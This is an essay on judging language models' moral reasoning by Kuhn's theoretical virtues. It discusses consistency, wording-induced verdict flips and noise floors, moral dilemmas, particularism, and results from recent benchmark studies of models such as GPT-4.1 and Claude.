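# Consistency, scope and simplicity as tests of AI moral reasoning

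## Kuhn's five criteria and moral reasoning without agreed answers

Theoretical virtues are features of a theory, such as consistency or simplicity, that count in its favour. Scientists rely on them when rival theories fit the observations about equally well, and moral philosophers use a similar list to compare accounts of right and wrong. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now give moral advice, and the virtues may help researchers who test that advice to tell good moral reasoning from bad, even where people disagree about the right answer.

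A case from Hooker's *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action* shows the difficulty. An employee signs an agreement not to undermine the boss's authority, and later learns that the boss blames others for his own mistakes and claims credit for their ideas. Someone then asks the employee directly whether the boss admits his mistakes. The employee can keep the agreement only by lying, because telling the truth would undermine the boss, and staying silent would lead the questioner to the same conclusion.

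Suppose the employee asks a chatbot what to do. One sensible adviser would say to tell the truth, and another might say that promises should be kept and that the boss's faults are fairly ordinary. An evaluator grading the reply can't look up the right answer. But a reply that weighs the promise against the lie is surely better than one that overlooks the promise, whatever it concludes.

### Grading without an answer key

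*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, the researchers still compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as labels from paid crowd workers or expert judgments. All but one of the papers scored verdicts, that is, judgments on particular cases.

Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to stop scoring moral reasoning against an answer key in all but extreme cases. They start from what the political philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism. On most moral problems beyond a certain complexity, reasonable people reach different answers, and no one group has the standing to make its answers the key. The argument depends only on evaluators having no agreed way to find the true answers, which is a weaker claim than that no true answers exist.

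Snoswell and colleagues argue that a majority vote wouldn't settle the matter, because different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, there is no neutral way to choose among them, and the combined judgments may well contradict each other. They cite work by Christian List and Philip Pettit on this, and the employee's case shows how such contradictions can arise. Suppose three annotators agree that the employee should protect the boss if, and only if, the promise still binds and the lie would harm nobody. Ann thinks that the promise binds and the lie is harmless, so she votes for protecting the boss. Ben thinks the promise binds but the lie does harm, and Cara thinks the lie is harmless but the promise has lapsed, so both vote against. Majorities therefore hold that the promise binds, that the lie is harmless, and that the employee should not protect the boss. Together,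 these majority judgments contradict the rule that all three annotators accept, even though each annotator's own judgments are consistent.

How much this hurts an actual benchmark depends on what the benchmark collects. If annotators give a single label per case, no contradiction can arise within a case, but labels on different cases can still conflict if a shared principle connects them. I think the point about disagreement is the more important of the two, because it applies even to a single label.

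In place of the key, Snoswell and colleagues propose to ask of a model what people in a pluralistic society ask of each other, which is to be reasonable. A reasonable agent, on their account:

- reaches verdicts that fall within an acceptable range
- can justify those verdicts with adequate reasons
- is consistent over morally similar situations
- makes reasonable mistakes when it makes them

These criteria are meant to help people cooperate with an AI agent. People can predict how an agent that meets them will respond to a moral reason, trust it to comply with reasons it has already endorsed, and guard against errors whose pattern they understand.

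Few researchers have measured any of this. By the survey's count 28 papers (41%) checked consistency across similar scenarios or repeated queries, and ten looked at whether verdicts were reasonable as opposed to matching a reference answer. (The discussion later in the same paper calls the acceptable range "still untouched", which sits awkwardly with the ten.)

The acceptable range also brings back part of the old problem, because someone has to set it, and people who disagree about whether the employee should lie may also disagree about whether lying is a reasonable option. They should disagree less about the range than about the single best answer, but the range is still a kind of answer key. Consistency is easier to evaluate. An evaluator can check whether a model treats two similar cases alike without first deciding the right answer to either, though they still have to judge whether the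 cases are similar in the ways that matter. Consistency is also only one of several criteria that philosophers of science have debated for half a century.

### Kuhn's list

The list comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he had argued that proof can't settle the choice between an established theory and its challenger. Critics took him to be saying that scientists choose by "mob psychology". Kuhn replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a lecture he gave in 1973 and published in 1977, that scientists do share standards for a good theory. He picked out five, without claiming that the list was complete:

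- Accuracy: within the theory's domain, what follows from it agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory is free of contradiction (internal consistency) and also agrees with other accepted theories about related parts of nature (external consistency).
- Scope: the theory's consequences reach far beyond the observations it was first built to explain.
- Simplicity: the theory brings order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated from one another and, taken together, confused.
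- Fruitfulness: the theory discloses new phenomena, or connections that nobody had noticed among known ones.

Kuhn acknowledges that his list is fairly conventional, but he sees two difficulties when scientists apply it. Each criterion is imprecise, so people who accept it can legitimately differ over what it implies in a concrete case. The criteria can also conflict, since one may favor a theory while another favors its rival.

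Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put a motionless earth at the centre, and that of Copernicus, which put the sun there. Kuhn thinks accuracy comes closest of the five criteria to being decisive, but the Copernican system was no more accurate than the Ptolemaic one until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. If Kepler had gone by accuracy alone, he would have had no reason to take up the Copernican system.

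An astronomer who cared only about consistency had to stay with Ptolemy's system rather than adopt Copernicus's. Both systems were internally consistent, but the physics of the day relied on a stationary central earth to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds drift slowly. Copernicus's moving earth contradicted those explanations.

Simplicity is the messier case because the word had two senses, which gave different results. The Copernican and Ptolemaic systems were about equal in the labour needed to work out a planet's position. But Copernicus needed less mathematical apparatus to explain the broad features of planetary motion, such as why planets sometimes drift backwards against the stars and why Mercury and Venus never stray far from the sun. He could account for these in outline with one circle per planet, while Ptolemy needed two. This second sense mattered a great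 deal to Kepler and Galileo, but Kuhn points out that it was not the most natural one for professional astronomers, whose job was to compute positions. Two astronomers could therefore value simplicity, apply it competently, and still disagree about whether it favoured Copernicus.

The eighteenth-century dispute over combustion shows that a single criterion, accuracy, can favor different theories in different areas. In the older theory, a burning substance gives off something called phlogiston, while in the newer one it combines with oxygen. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which phlogiston chemists had scarcely tried to do. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals are much more alike than the ores they come from, and the oxygen theory could not. To choose on grounds of accuracy, a chemist had to decide which area mattered more,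 and Kuhn holds that chemists could differ about that without violating any of the five criteria, or any others one might add.

Other philosophers have proposed longer lists than Kuhn's. Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, names twelve virtues and sorts them into four classes: evidential, coherential, aesthetic and diachronic (virtues that a theory can show only over time). Some of the additions come from splitting Kuhn's criteria. Keas divides consistency, for example, into internal consistency, internal coherence (the parts form a plausible whole, with nothing tacked on to fix an isolated problem) and fit with other warranted beliefs. A finer list makes the criteria somewhat more precise, but it also creates more ways for them to conflict. Kuhn had his own reason for keeping the list short. In a passage that Keas quotes, he says that such values are permanent features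 of science if the list stays short and the specification stays vague.

### How the criteria entered ethics

Moral philosophers have their own versions of the list, and Zhao collects several in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*. Shelly Kagan asks for simplicity, power and overall coherence. Mark Timmons asks for consistency and explanatory power. Brad Hooker's list includes generality, a unified foundation, codifiability (whether rules can capture the theory) and commensurability (roughly, whether competing considerations share a common scale). Timmons's textbook *Moral theory* (2022) also has an appendix on standards for evaluating moral theories.

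These three lists, as Zhao reports them, partly overlap with Kuhn's, but none includes fruitfulness. Some criteria for moral theories also have no counterpart in science. For example, Hooker's *Introduction* (2000) to his book *Ideal Code, Real World* argues that, other things being roughly equal, a moral theory with an impartial foundation is preferable to one without. Impartiality looks like a moral commitment, so an evaluator who put it on a checklist for AI systems would be taking a side, even if a widely shared one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) adds applicability, the requirement that people can use the theory to guide what they do, which seems well suited to a chatbot giving advice.

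Some philosophers doubt that criteria for judging scientific theories can legitimately be applied to moral ones. In *Why One Basic Principle?*, Brand-Ballard (2007) reports that critics have attributed the appeal of moral theories with a single basic principle to an excessive taste for simplicity or a wish to mimic natural science. The worry is fair, but it applies to some of the five criteria more than others. Someone who sees no reason to expect morality to be simple can still object to a moral outlook that contradicts itself.

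Of Kuhn's five criteria, accuracy needs the most adapting for moral reasoning, because no instrument can measure the wrongness of a lie. Something else has to serve as the data, usually considered judgments, which are moral judgments that a person holds with confidence after reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as the phenomena that a moral theory should cover. Kagan (1998), in *Normative Ethics*, uses a broader set and tests a theory against opinions about cases, principles, the nature of morality and what counts as an adequate explanation. Some of these opinions are much harder to give up than others.

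The usual method for fitting moral judgments and principles together is called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with considered judgments about cases and looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the two fit, which is the equilibrium. Many people think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five patients with the organs, yet that the driver of a runaway trolley may turn it away from five people towards one. They can look for a principle that separates the two cases or conclude that one of the judgments was a mistake, and the method does not settle in advance which they should do.

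Both of Kuhn's difficulties also arise when the criteria are applied to ethics, and simplicity is ambiguous in nearly the same way. Act-consequentialism, the theory that an act is right if it produces at least as much good as any alternative would, has a very simple apparatus because it consists of one principle. But applying it case by case takes a lot of labour. Hooker says that people often lack the information to work out the consequences, or can get it only with more effort than it is worth, and that they may miscalculate even when they have it. A short list of duties (keep promises, tell the truth, don't steal) has more principles but takes far less work in easy cases. An evaluator who gives marks for simplicity has to say whether that means having few principles or being easy to apply.

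### What counts as an AI system's theory

Copernicus wrote his theory down in a book, but it is much less clear what the criteria apply to in a language model. A tester could treat at least three things as the model's theory: the pattern of its verdicts over many cases, the general principles it states when asked, and the reasoning it writes out for a particular answer. A high score on one does not imply a high score on the others.

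A tester can check a model's verdicts for consistency and compare them with considered judgments without knowing how the model produced them, but can't judge simplicity from the verdicts alone. Zhao calls a set of basic principles simple if it contains few principles and uses few basic moral concepts, and a list of verdicts contains no principles to count. The tester has to supply principles that fit the verdicts, and more than one set will always fit a finite list. Human verdicts raise the same problem because, as Hooker observes, everyday moral thought mostly runs without principles. Someone who sees a stranger about to step backwards into a pothole, for example, just shouts a warning. The person may have a standing sensitivity to such dangers that an observer could express as a principle, but the person need not have thought of that principle.

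Even a complete set of verdicts may not show which principle lies behind them, because two moral theories can agree in all their implications. Philosophers call such theories extensionally equivalent, according to *Standards of Evaluation*, a course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi. Theories that agree only about ordinary cases are more common. Hooker compares act-consequentialism with rule-consequentialism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected results. The two can recommend the same everyday habits of keeping promises and telling the truth, but they disagree about why breaking a promise is wrong. So even if a model gave the same verdicts as a rule-consequentialist on a thousand ordinary cases, a tester couldn't conclude that rule-consequentialism was its principle.

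Another reason to be careful with verdict scores is how the test cases are written. Snoswell and colleagues complain that, with one possible exception, the papers they surveyed used cases in which the experimenter had already picked out the morally relevant facts. In their view, picking out those facts is 99% of the work. The employee's case is written this way too. A real employee would more likely send the chatbot a long, rambling complaint about work with the promise buried in the middle, and a model that handles the tidy version well might miss the promise.

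Stated principles are the easiest thing to grade by Kuhn's list and probably the least informative taken alone. A model asked for its view of promises may answer that no promise obliges anyone to deceive others. That principle is simple, broad and internally consistent. If the tester then presented ten versions of the employee's case, each set in a different workplace, and the model recommended the lie in four of them, the principle would still score well even though four of the verdicts contradicted it. Conversely, a model could give consistent verdicts across all ten versions but state a different principle each time it was asked for one, much as fluent speakers of a language follow grammatical rules that they state badly.

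A model's written reasoning usually cites a principle and ends in a verdict, but whether the principle actually led to the verdict is an open question. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models for justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, nearly always by having people rate it. None tested whether the verdicts were actually based on the justifications. A model might reach its verdict in some other way and then write a persuasive justification, and the raters would be grading the justification. Snoswell and colleagues think this matters because a justification has value only if it expresses considerations that the agent would treat as equally binding in other similar cases.

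That suggests a test. Suppose the chatbot advises against lying and says the reason is that the lie would deceive the questioner. The tester changes the story so that the questioner already knows all about the boss and is only making conversation. Then the tester restores the original story and changes something the chatbot never mentioned, such as the boss's nationality. If the verdict stays the same after the first change but changes after the second, the stated reason probably wasn't what determined the verdict. The first result alone would prove little, since a verdict can have several good reasons and survive the loss of one.

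A mismatch between a model's stated principle and its reasoning is not always a fault, though. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory can define the right act as the one that promotes the most good without telling anyone to think about promoting the most good. A model that professes act-consequentialism and then reasons about the employee's case entirely in terms of honesty and promises may therefore be reasoning just as an act-consequentialist would recommend, even if it looks incoherent to a tester. Before marking the model down, the tester would need to ask whether it offered its principle as a criterion or as a procedure.

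Developers and users can tell a model to reason within a particular religious or professional ethic, and its verdicts may change accordingly. Snoswell and colleagues call this steerability. Only 13 of the papers they surveyed tested it, and they would like to see more of it, within reasonable bounds. But a model that people can steer well has a different pattern of verdicts for each set of instructions, so pooling answers given under different instructions will make good steering look like inconsistency. A tester therefore has to keep the instructions fixed while varying the case.

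## What consistency requires of moral judgments

A model's moral judgments can be inconsistent in at least five ways, and a model can show some of these inconsistencies without the others. Kuhn's distinction between internal and external consistency is therefore too coarse for testing a chatbot.

### Five demands

At a minimum, a system's verdicts must not contradict each other. Suppose a chatbot tells a nurse that she must give a patient his diagnosis, and later in the same conversation says that she may keep it from him. If nothing about the patient has changed, the two verdicts can't both be right.

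A verdict should also stay the same when only the wording or the order of the question changes. In Zhao's example, people tend to regard a policy as safe when they hear that it has a 90% chance of success, and as risky when they hear that it has a 10% chance of failure. Both descriptions give the same odds, so someone who approves of the policy under one and rejects it under the other is being inconsistent.

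Consistency requires treating like cases alike, a requirement the Oxford philosopher Richard Hare called universalizability. Anyone who judges that a person ought to do something must judge the same of anyone else in a situation with the same general features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells his example of a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he accepts a principle by which C ought to imprison him. B can't avoid this conclusion by pointing out that he is B and not A, because a difference in identity alone isn't relevant.

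Universalizability rules out less than one might expect. Hare distinguished universal principles, which mention no particular individual, from general ones, which cover a wide class of acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is far less general than "always tell the truth", but just as universal. A person whose principle is "don't lie to your friends" can therefore lie to strangers without inconsistency, as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. If the principle is bad, it is because it is partial to friends.

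A system's verdicts should also agree with its stated principles. Suppose a model's stated principle is that breaking promises is wrong, but it approves of a teacher who misses a promised meeting with a student to help an accident victim. Dancy separates absolute principles, on which every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, from contributory ones, on which breaking a promise always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. The verdict about the teacher contradicts only the absolute principle, so a tester has to find out which kind of principle was stated before counting the verdict as inconsistent.

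Finally, moral judgments should agree with accepted facts and theories outside ethics. A chatbot that tells a parent not to vaccinate a child because vaccines cause autism may have a good principle about not harming children, but its medical claim is false. It would meet the other four demands if it gave every parent the same terrible advice, however they worded the question.

### Why a changed verdict looks like an error

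Researchers who test language models mostly look for flips, which are cases where the verdict changes along with the wording, order or framing. A flip is attractive as evidence because it seems to reveal a mistake without an answer key. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The two prompts describe the same case.
2. The same case has the same moral status.
3. The model's verdicts on the two prompts differ.
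4. So at least one of the verdicts is mistaken.

A consistency test should count a model's answers as inconsistent only when they conflict. If a model calls a donation permissible in one run and obligatory in another, its answers differ, but both could be true because an obligatory act is also permissible. If it calls the same donation wrong in one run and not wrong in another, its answers do conflict.

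The conclusion also depends on the assumption that moral verdicts can be mistaken. Zhao points out that moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths, can easily explain what is bad about inconsistency, because reality contains no contradictions and so contradictory verdicts can't both match it. People who deny that there are moral truths need another explanation. Zhao considers one that he credits to Allan Gibbard, which is that an inconsistent morality fails to serve its purpose because it gives no clear guidance. Zhao doubts that practical convenience is the right sort of reason for accepting a moral conclusion. But a tester is rating an adviser, not drawing a moral conclusion about the case, and an adviser whose answer depends on a trivial choice of phrase is a poor one whether or not there are moral truths.

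### Whether the two prompts describe the same case

The premise most likely to fail in practice is that both prompts describe the same case. It can fail when the narrator changes. In one prompt a woman writes, "I read my sister's diary because I was afraid she would hurt herself." In the other the sister writes, "My sister read my diary because she was afraid I would hurt myself." The act is supposedly the same, but the prompts give different evidence about it. People who describe their own conduct have a reason to choose flattering facts, and only the woman who read the diary knows at first hand why she did it. When the sister reports the same motive, she is granting a point in the other woman's favour, which makes the motive more believable. A careful human judge might therefore be harder on the diary reader in the first version, because the evidence for her motive is weaker.

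Even logically equivalent descriptions can carry different information. An official who says that a policy has a "10% chance of failure" may be hinting that such policies usually fail less often. A tester can reduce this problem by adding that both descriptions are complete and true, though the model may not treat that statement as true.

Sometimes the researchers themselves change the moral content of the questions. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether three models could reason consistently within a single ethical tradition, such as deontology (roughly, the ethics of duties and rules) or utilitarianism. For each scenario and each tradition, they wrote three questions, turned the three answers into logical statements, and compared them in pairs. They call the scenarios in each set "morally equivalent", but they also say that the questions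 vary to reflect "slightly different moral tensions" as well as differences of style. If one question puts more weight on honesty and another on the harm that honesty would do, a model could answer them differently and be right both times. Some of the contradictions they count may well be real, but the design makes it hard to know how many.

Nokhiz and colleagues used a mix of AI agents and human annotators to translate the answers into logic, and a mistake in translation could also produce a contradiction that wasn't in the answers. Reversing the order of two options, or asking for "A or B" where the original asked for "yes or no", is a less interesting test than rewriting the story, but it leaves much less room for this kind of doubt.

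### Whether the same case has the same moral status

The premise that the same case has the same moral status is much safer. When two prompts describe the same act, the premise means only that the act isn't both wrong and not wrong. When they describe two separate acts that are exactly alike, the premise relies on supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* explains this as the idea that two acts or states of affairs can't differ ethically unless they also differ in some natural respect. Franzén's *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* gives the example of Saint Francis. If he is a good man, then any other man exactly like him in every non-evaluative respect must also be good.

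Roberts reports in *The Truth in the Truth in Particularism* that Joseph Raz saw no reason to believe in supervenience, because he thought it explains nothing. That objection seems weak here, since a tester only needs supervenience to be true. Most rewording tests don't even depend on it, because their prompts all describe the same act.

Moral relativists can accept the premise too, if the description of the case includes the community whose standards apply. This matters when a tester translates a prompt from, say, English into Arabic, because a model may infer from the language where the events happened.

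### Changed answers without a changed view

Even if the prompts describe the same case and the verdicts conflict, the model has not necessarily changed its view.

A judge may give different answers to the same case because the considerations on each side are almost equal. If the tester allows only "wrong" or "permissible", a judge who thinks the case could go either way has to pick one, and may pick differently next time. One of the two answers may still be mistaken, but the mistake is slight and partly due to the answer format. If the tester also offered "close call", the judge might give the same answer every time.

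Or the model may hold a defensible mixture of views. Suppose it gives 60% credence to a theory on which the employee's lie is wrong and 40% to a theory on which it isn't, and it answers "wrong" in 60% of runs. Two runs will then disagree 48% of the time, even though the credences never change. The uncertainty is reasonable, but these answers hide it, because each user sees only one answer and doesn't know that another user got the opposite one. It would be better for the model to say that the question is contested and explain why. The flips are a fault in how the model communicates and don't show that its moral outlook is incoherent.

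### Moral dilemmas

Genuine moral dilemmas are a harder challenge, because two opposed verdicts might both be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes Jean-Paul Sartre's student, whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to avenge his brother and fight an unjust aggressor, but his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. He believed that he ought to fight and that he ought to stay, and he couldn't do both.

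In a genuine dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things, can do each but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Some conflicts of duties don't meet this definition. If a friend who is out of his mind asks for the return of a weapon you borrowed, the duty to prevent harm clearly overrides the duty to return it. Being unable to work out what to do isn't enough to make a conflict a dilemma either. Some people would say that Sartre's student is only unsure about the consequences, and that he ought to fight if he could make a real difference and stay if he couldn't.

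Many philosophers, including Kant and Mill, have assumed that a good moral theory allows no dilemmas. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that dilemmas are real and don't make a moral code inconsistent. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. "Keep your promises" and "help accident victims" are consistent by this definition, since there could be a world in which no accident ever delays anyone on the way to an appointment. Greenspan (1983) illustrates Marcus's view with a doctor who ought to save each of two patients in equal need but can't save both.

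The two verdicts about the student don't contradict each other as they stand. The contradictory of "he ought to fight" is "it is not the case that he ought to fight", which is a different claim from "he ought to stay". To get a contradiction, one has to add principles about how obligation works:

1. The student ought to fight, and he ought to stay.
2. He can't do both, so staying means not fighting.
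3. If someone ought to do a thing, they ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. So he ought not to fight.
4. No act is both obligatory and forbidden. Since he ought to fight, it is not the case that he ought not to.

The last two lines contradict each other. People who believe in dilemmas commonly respond by rejecting the principle in the third line. Their opponents keep both principles and conclude that there are no genuine dilemmas. A similar argument uses two other principles, that "ought" implies "can" and that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Bernard Williams, for example, rejected the second.

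This matters for any test that translates a model's answers into formal logic and checks them by computer. If the program treats "he ought to fight" and "he ought not to fight" as a contradiction, the test's designers have taken a side in the dispute, perhaps without noticing. They could avoid this by asking the model whether he ought to fight, yes or no, and checking whether it gives both answers.

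It is less clear that dilemmas excuse a model that tells the student to fight on Monday and to stay on Tuesday. If Marcus is right, both answers are true, but each leaves out one of the student's two duties, and a complete answer would describe both every time. Opponents of dilemmas may say that one duty prevails, in which case one of the answers is mistaken. Or they may say that the duties are evenly balanced and the student ought to fulfill one or the other, just as someone who can save only one of two drowning people ought to save one but may choose either. In that case, "you ought to fight" and "you ought to stay" are both too strong, because either choice is permissible. On any of these views, the model could have done better than to give the student a different flat instruction each day.

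Marcus's standard is also rather low for an adviser. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, describes a defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets and must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. Her duties are consistent by Marcus's definition because she could fulfil both in a possible world where clients never lie, but that doesn't help her when a client does lie. McConnell thinks philosophers who object to dilemmas want a theory to determine what the person should do, and have mistaken this for consistency.

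McConnell also shows that a theory can give each person clear guidance and still put people in conflict. Sally and Frank have each promised their daughter the same kind of doll, and the only shop in town has one left. Neither knows about the other's promise. Under act utilitarianism, a form of act-consequentialism, each should buy the doll, judging by the consequences each can foresee. If a chatbot told both of them to buy it, they couldn't both succeed, but the chatbot wouldn't have contradicted itself. A tester who pooled advice to different people could mistake this for an inconsistency.

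### Particularism

Dilemmas raise doubts about when two verdicts conflict, and particularists raise doubts about when two cases are alike. Dancy holds that a feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another, and make no difference in a third. He thinks all reasons work this way, including reasons for belief. Normally, the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe that it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. Similarly, he thinks that being considerate usually makes an act better, but that wiping a torturer's brow is no better for being considerate.

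If Dancy is right, a common way of testing models is unreliable. A tester sees a model treat a promise as a reason in one story, adds a promise to another story, and marks the model down if the promise makes no difference. A particularist would say that because the promise mattered in the first story, it might matter in the second, but it doesn't have to. Someone may have used threats to extract the second promise, for example.

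Generalists, who think moral thought depends on principles, can reply by building the exception into the principle, so that only a promise made without threats counts. Dancy answers that the absence of threats only enables the promise to be a reason for keeping it, and isn't itself a reason. Hooker thinks this distinction is unnecessary and wouldn't establish particularism even if it were sound. A tester doesn't have to settle this, because both sides agree that two cases can deserve different verdicts only if they differ in some relevant way. They disagree about what explanation a judge owes. A generalist might demand a principle that separates the cases, a particularist might be content with a reason, and some people would accept an unexplained conviction that a difference exists.

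Particularism can't justify a model changing its verdict when only the wording changes, because the case is the same. It offers some defense to a model that treats two similar cases differently, and probably more than testers should allow. Any two cases differ somehow, and a language model asked to justify itself can nearly always find a difference and make it sound important. Testers can guard against this by deciding before the test which differences would justify a change of verdict.

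### Flip rates and the noise floor

The usual measure of sensitivity to wording is the flip rate, the share of cases on which a model's verdict changes when the wording, order or framing changes. But most chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get different verdicts on different runs. The noise floor is the share of cases on which the verdict changes when the identical prompt is repeated.

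Suppose a model answers "wrong" with probability p and "permissible" otherwise. Two independent runs disagree if they give one of each answer, in either order. Each order has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 this is 18%, so a model that gives the same verdict nine times out of ten will appear to flip on almost a fifth of cases even if the tester changes nothing. A flip rate of 18% therefore means little until the tester knows how often the model's verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated.

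If the model answers "wrong" with probability p on the original prompt and q on a reworded one, the two verdicts differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This equals the average of the two prompts' noise floors plus (p − q)². The table gives examples.

| Chance of "wrong", original | Chance of "wrong", reworded | Noise floor, original | Noise floor, reworded | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
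| 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 90% | 95% | 18% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 90% | 70% | 18% | 42% | 34% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 18% | 82% |

In the third row, the new wording changes the model's chance of saying "wrong" by 20 percentage points, which is a lot, yet the flip rate is only four points above the average noise floor of 30%. A tester who measured the noise floor on the original prompt alone would see a gap of 16 points and overstate the effect on the flip rate. In the second row, the same tester would find fewer flips than the noise floor and might conclude that the wording did nothing, although it made the model more likely to say "wrong". It is better to run each prompt many times and compare the chances of "wrong" directly.

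An average over many cases also hides where the disagreement comes from. A noise floor of 18% could mean that the model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time on every case, or that it always gives the same verdict on 64% of cases and is equally likely to give either verdict on the other 36%. If people also find those 36% hard, the pattern looks much more like near-ties than carelessness. The measured rate also varies by chance, and varies more when there are fewer cases. If the true rate is 18%, a test of 100 cases can easily give anything from about 10% to 26%.

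Testers can remove most of the randomness by having the model always choose its most probable words, but this can make a tiny shift in the model's leaning look like a complete reversal. A model that gives "wrong" a 51% probability and "permissible" 49% will say "wrong" every time. If a new wording swaps those probabilities, it will say "permissible" every time.

A low flip rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. A model that answers "permissible" to every question, whether about a white lie or a murder, has a flip rate and a noise floor of zero. It gives like cases the same verdict, and its verdicts don't contradict each other, since an act and its omission can both be permissible. If its stated principle is that everything is permissible, its verdicts also agree with its principles.

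To catch such a model, a tester needs pairs of cases in which the verdict should change. For example, a surgeon might amputate a leg with the patient's consent in one case and against the patient's clear refusal in the other. A model that gives the same verdict on both has missed an important difference. The tester has to assume that consent matters here, but few reasonable people would object to that.

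## How consistent language models' moral judgments are

Language models usually give the same moral verdict when a trivial detail of a story changes. Their verdicts change much more often when the question, the answer options or the instructions change. Most measurements come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the tests on newer models are small.

Two older projects shaped how researchers test for consistency. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer and colleagues introduced MoralChoice, a set of short scenarios that each offer two possible actions. Some scenarios are ambiguous and others much less so. As Nokhiz and colleagues recount, the researchers gave the scenarios to 28 models and measured how consistently each model chose. In 2024, Bonagiri and colleagues proposed Semantic Graph Entropy (SaGE), which scores how much the meaning of a model's answers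 varies when the same question is reworded. Even the best models of the time gave divergent answers.

Those scores may not describe current systems, but MoralChoice's scenarios are still in use. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether models favour doing nothing, starting from 680 of the ambiguous scenarios.

### Small changes of wording

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest test of small changes. It used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts. For each post, a model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that it needed more information.

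Three of the 11 rewrites were surface edits: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail, or adding an irrelevant sentence (in one case, that the weather was unusually warm). These edits changed the verdict 7.5% of the time. Repeating the same prompt changed it 4% to 13% of the time, depending on the model, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits mostly have no more effect than repetition.

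That comparison makes the models look more consistent than they are. The published noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the identical prompt were not unanimous, whereas the flip rate compares a single new verdict with the majority verdict of those three runs. When one run differs from the other two, only two of the three pairs disagree, so the chance that two given runs disagree is about two thirds of the published figure. The table applies that correction.

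| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Flips to expect from randomness, at most | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

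Surface edits produced nearly three times as many flips as randomness could explain in GPT-4.1, but no more than randomness could explain in DeepSeek V3. Averaged over the four models, the edits probably changed a few verdicts in every hundred.

Some of those changes may have been justified. In one post about body image, Gemini removed the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight, which a careful judge might well want to know. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all kept the core conflict, but only 94% passed every check.

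Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, ran a much smaller test on newer models, giving 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered in an instant mode and in a thinking mode, in which it works through the problem before answering. Gemini's instant mode still allowed a minimal amount of thinking. Twenty of the scenarios formed ten pairs with the same content in different words. Every model gave matching yes-or-no verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs in both modes.

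Ten pairs are too few to establish much. A model that gives mismatched judgments on a fifth of such pairs overall would still match on at least nine out of ten more than a third of the time. Pooling the results helps a little, giving six mismatches in 100 comparisons across five models and two modes. But these comparisons all used the same ten pairs, which Madur wrote himself and no outside panel checked. The result is compatible with newer models being more consistent than older ones, and also with no improvement.

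### Point of view and the people involved

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the share of verdicts that flipped rose to 24.3% when they changed the point of view, far more than randomness would explain. They did this in two ways. Retelling the post in the third person, with the narrator called "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts. Keeping the first person but removing the forum's jargon flipped 21.3%.

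A change of narrator can change the evidence, which might justify some of the changed verdicts in the third-person version. But nearly as many verdicts change in the first-person version, where the same narrator tells the same story, so a change of narrator can't explain those.

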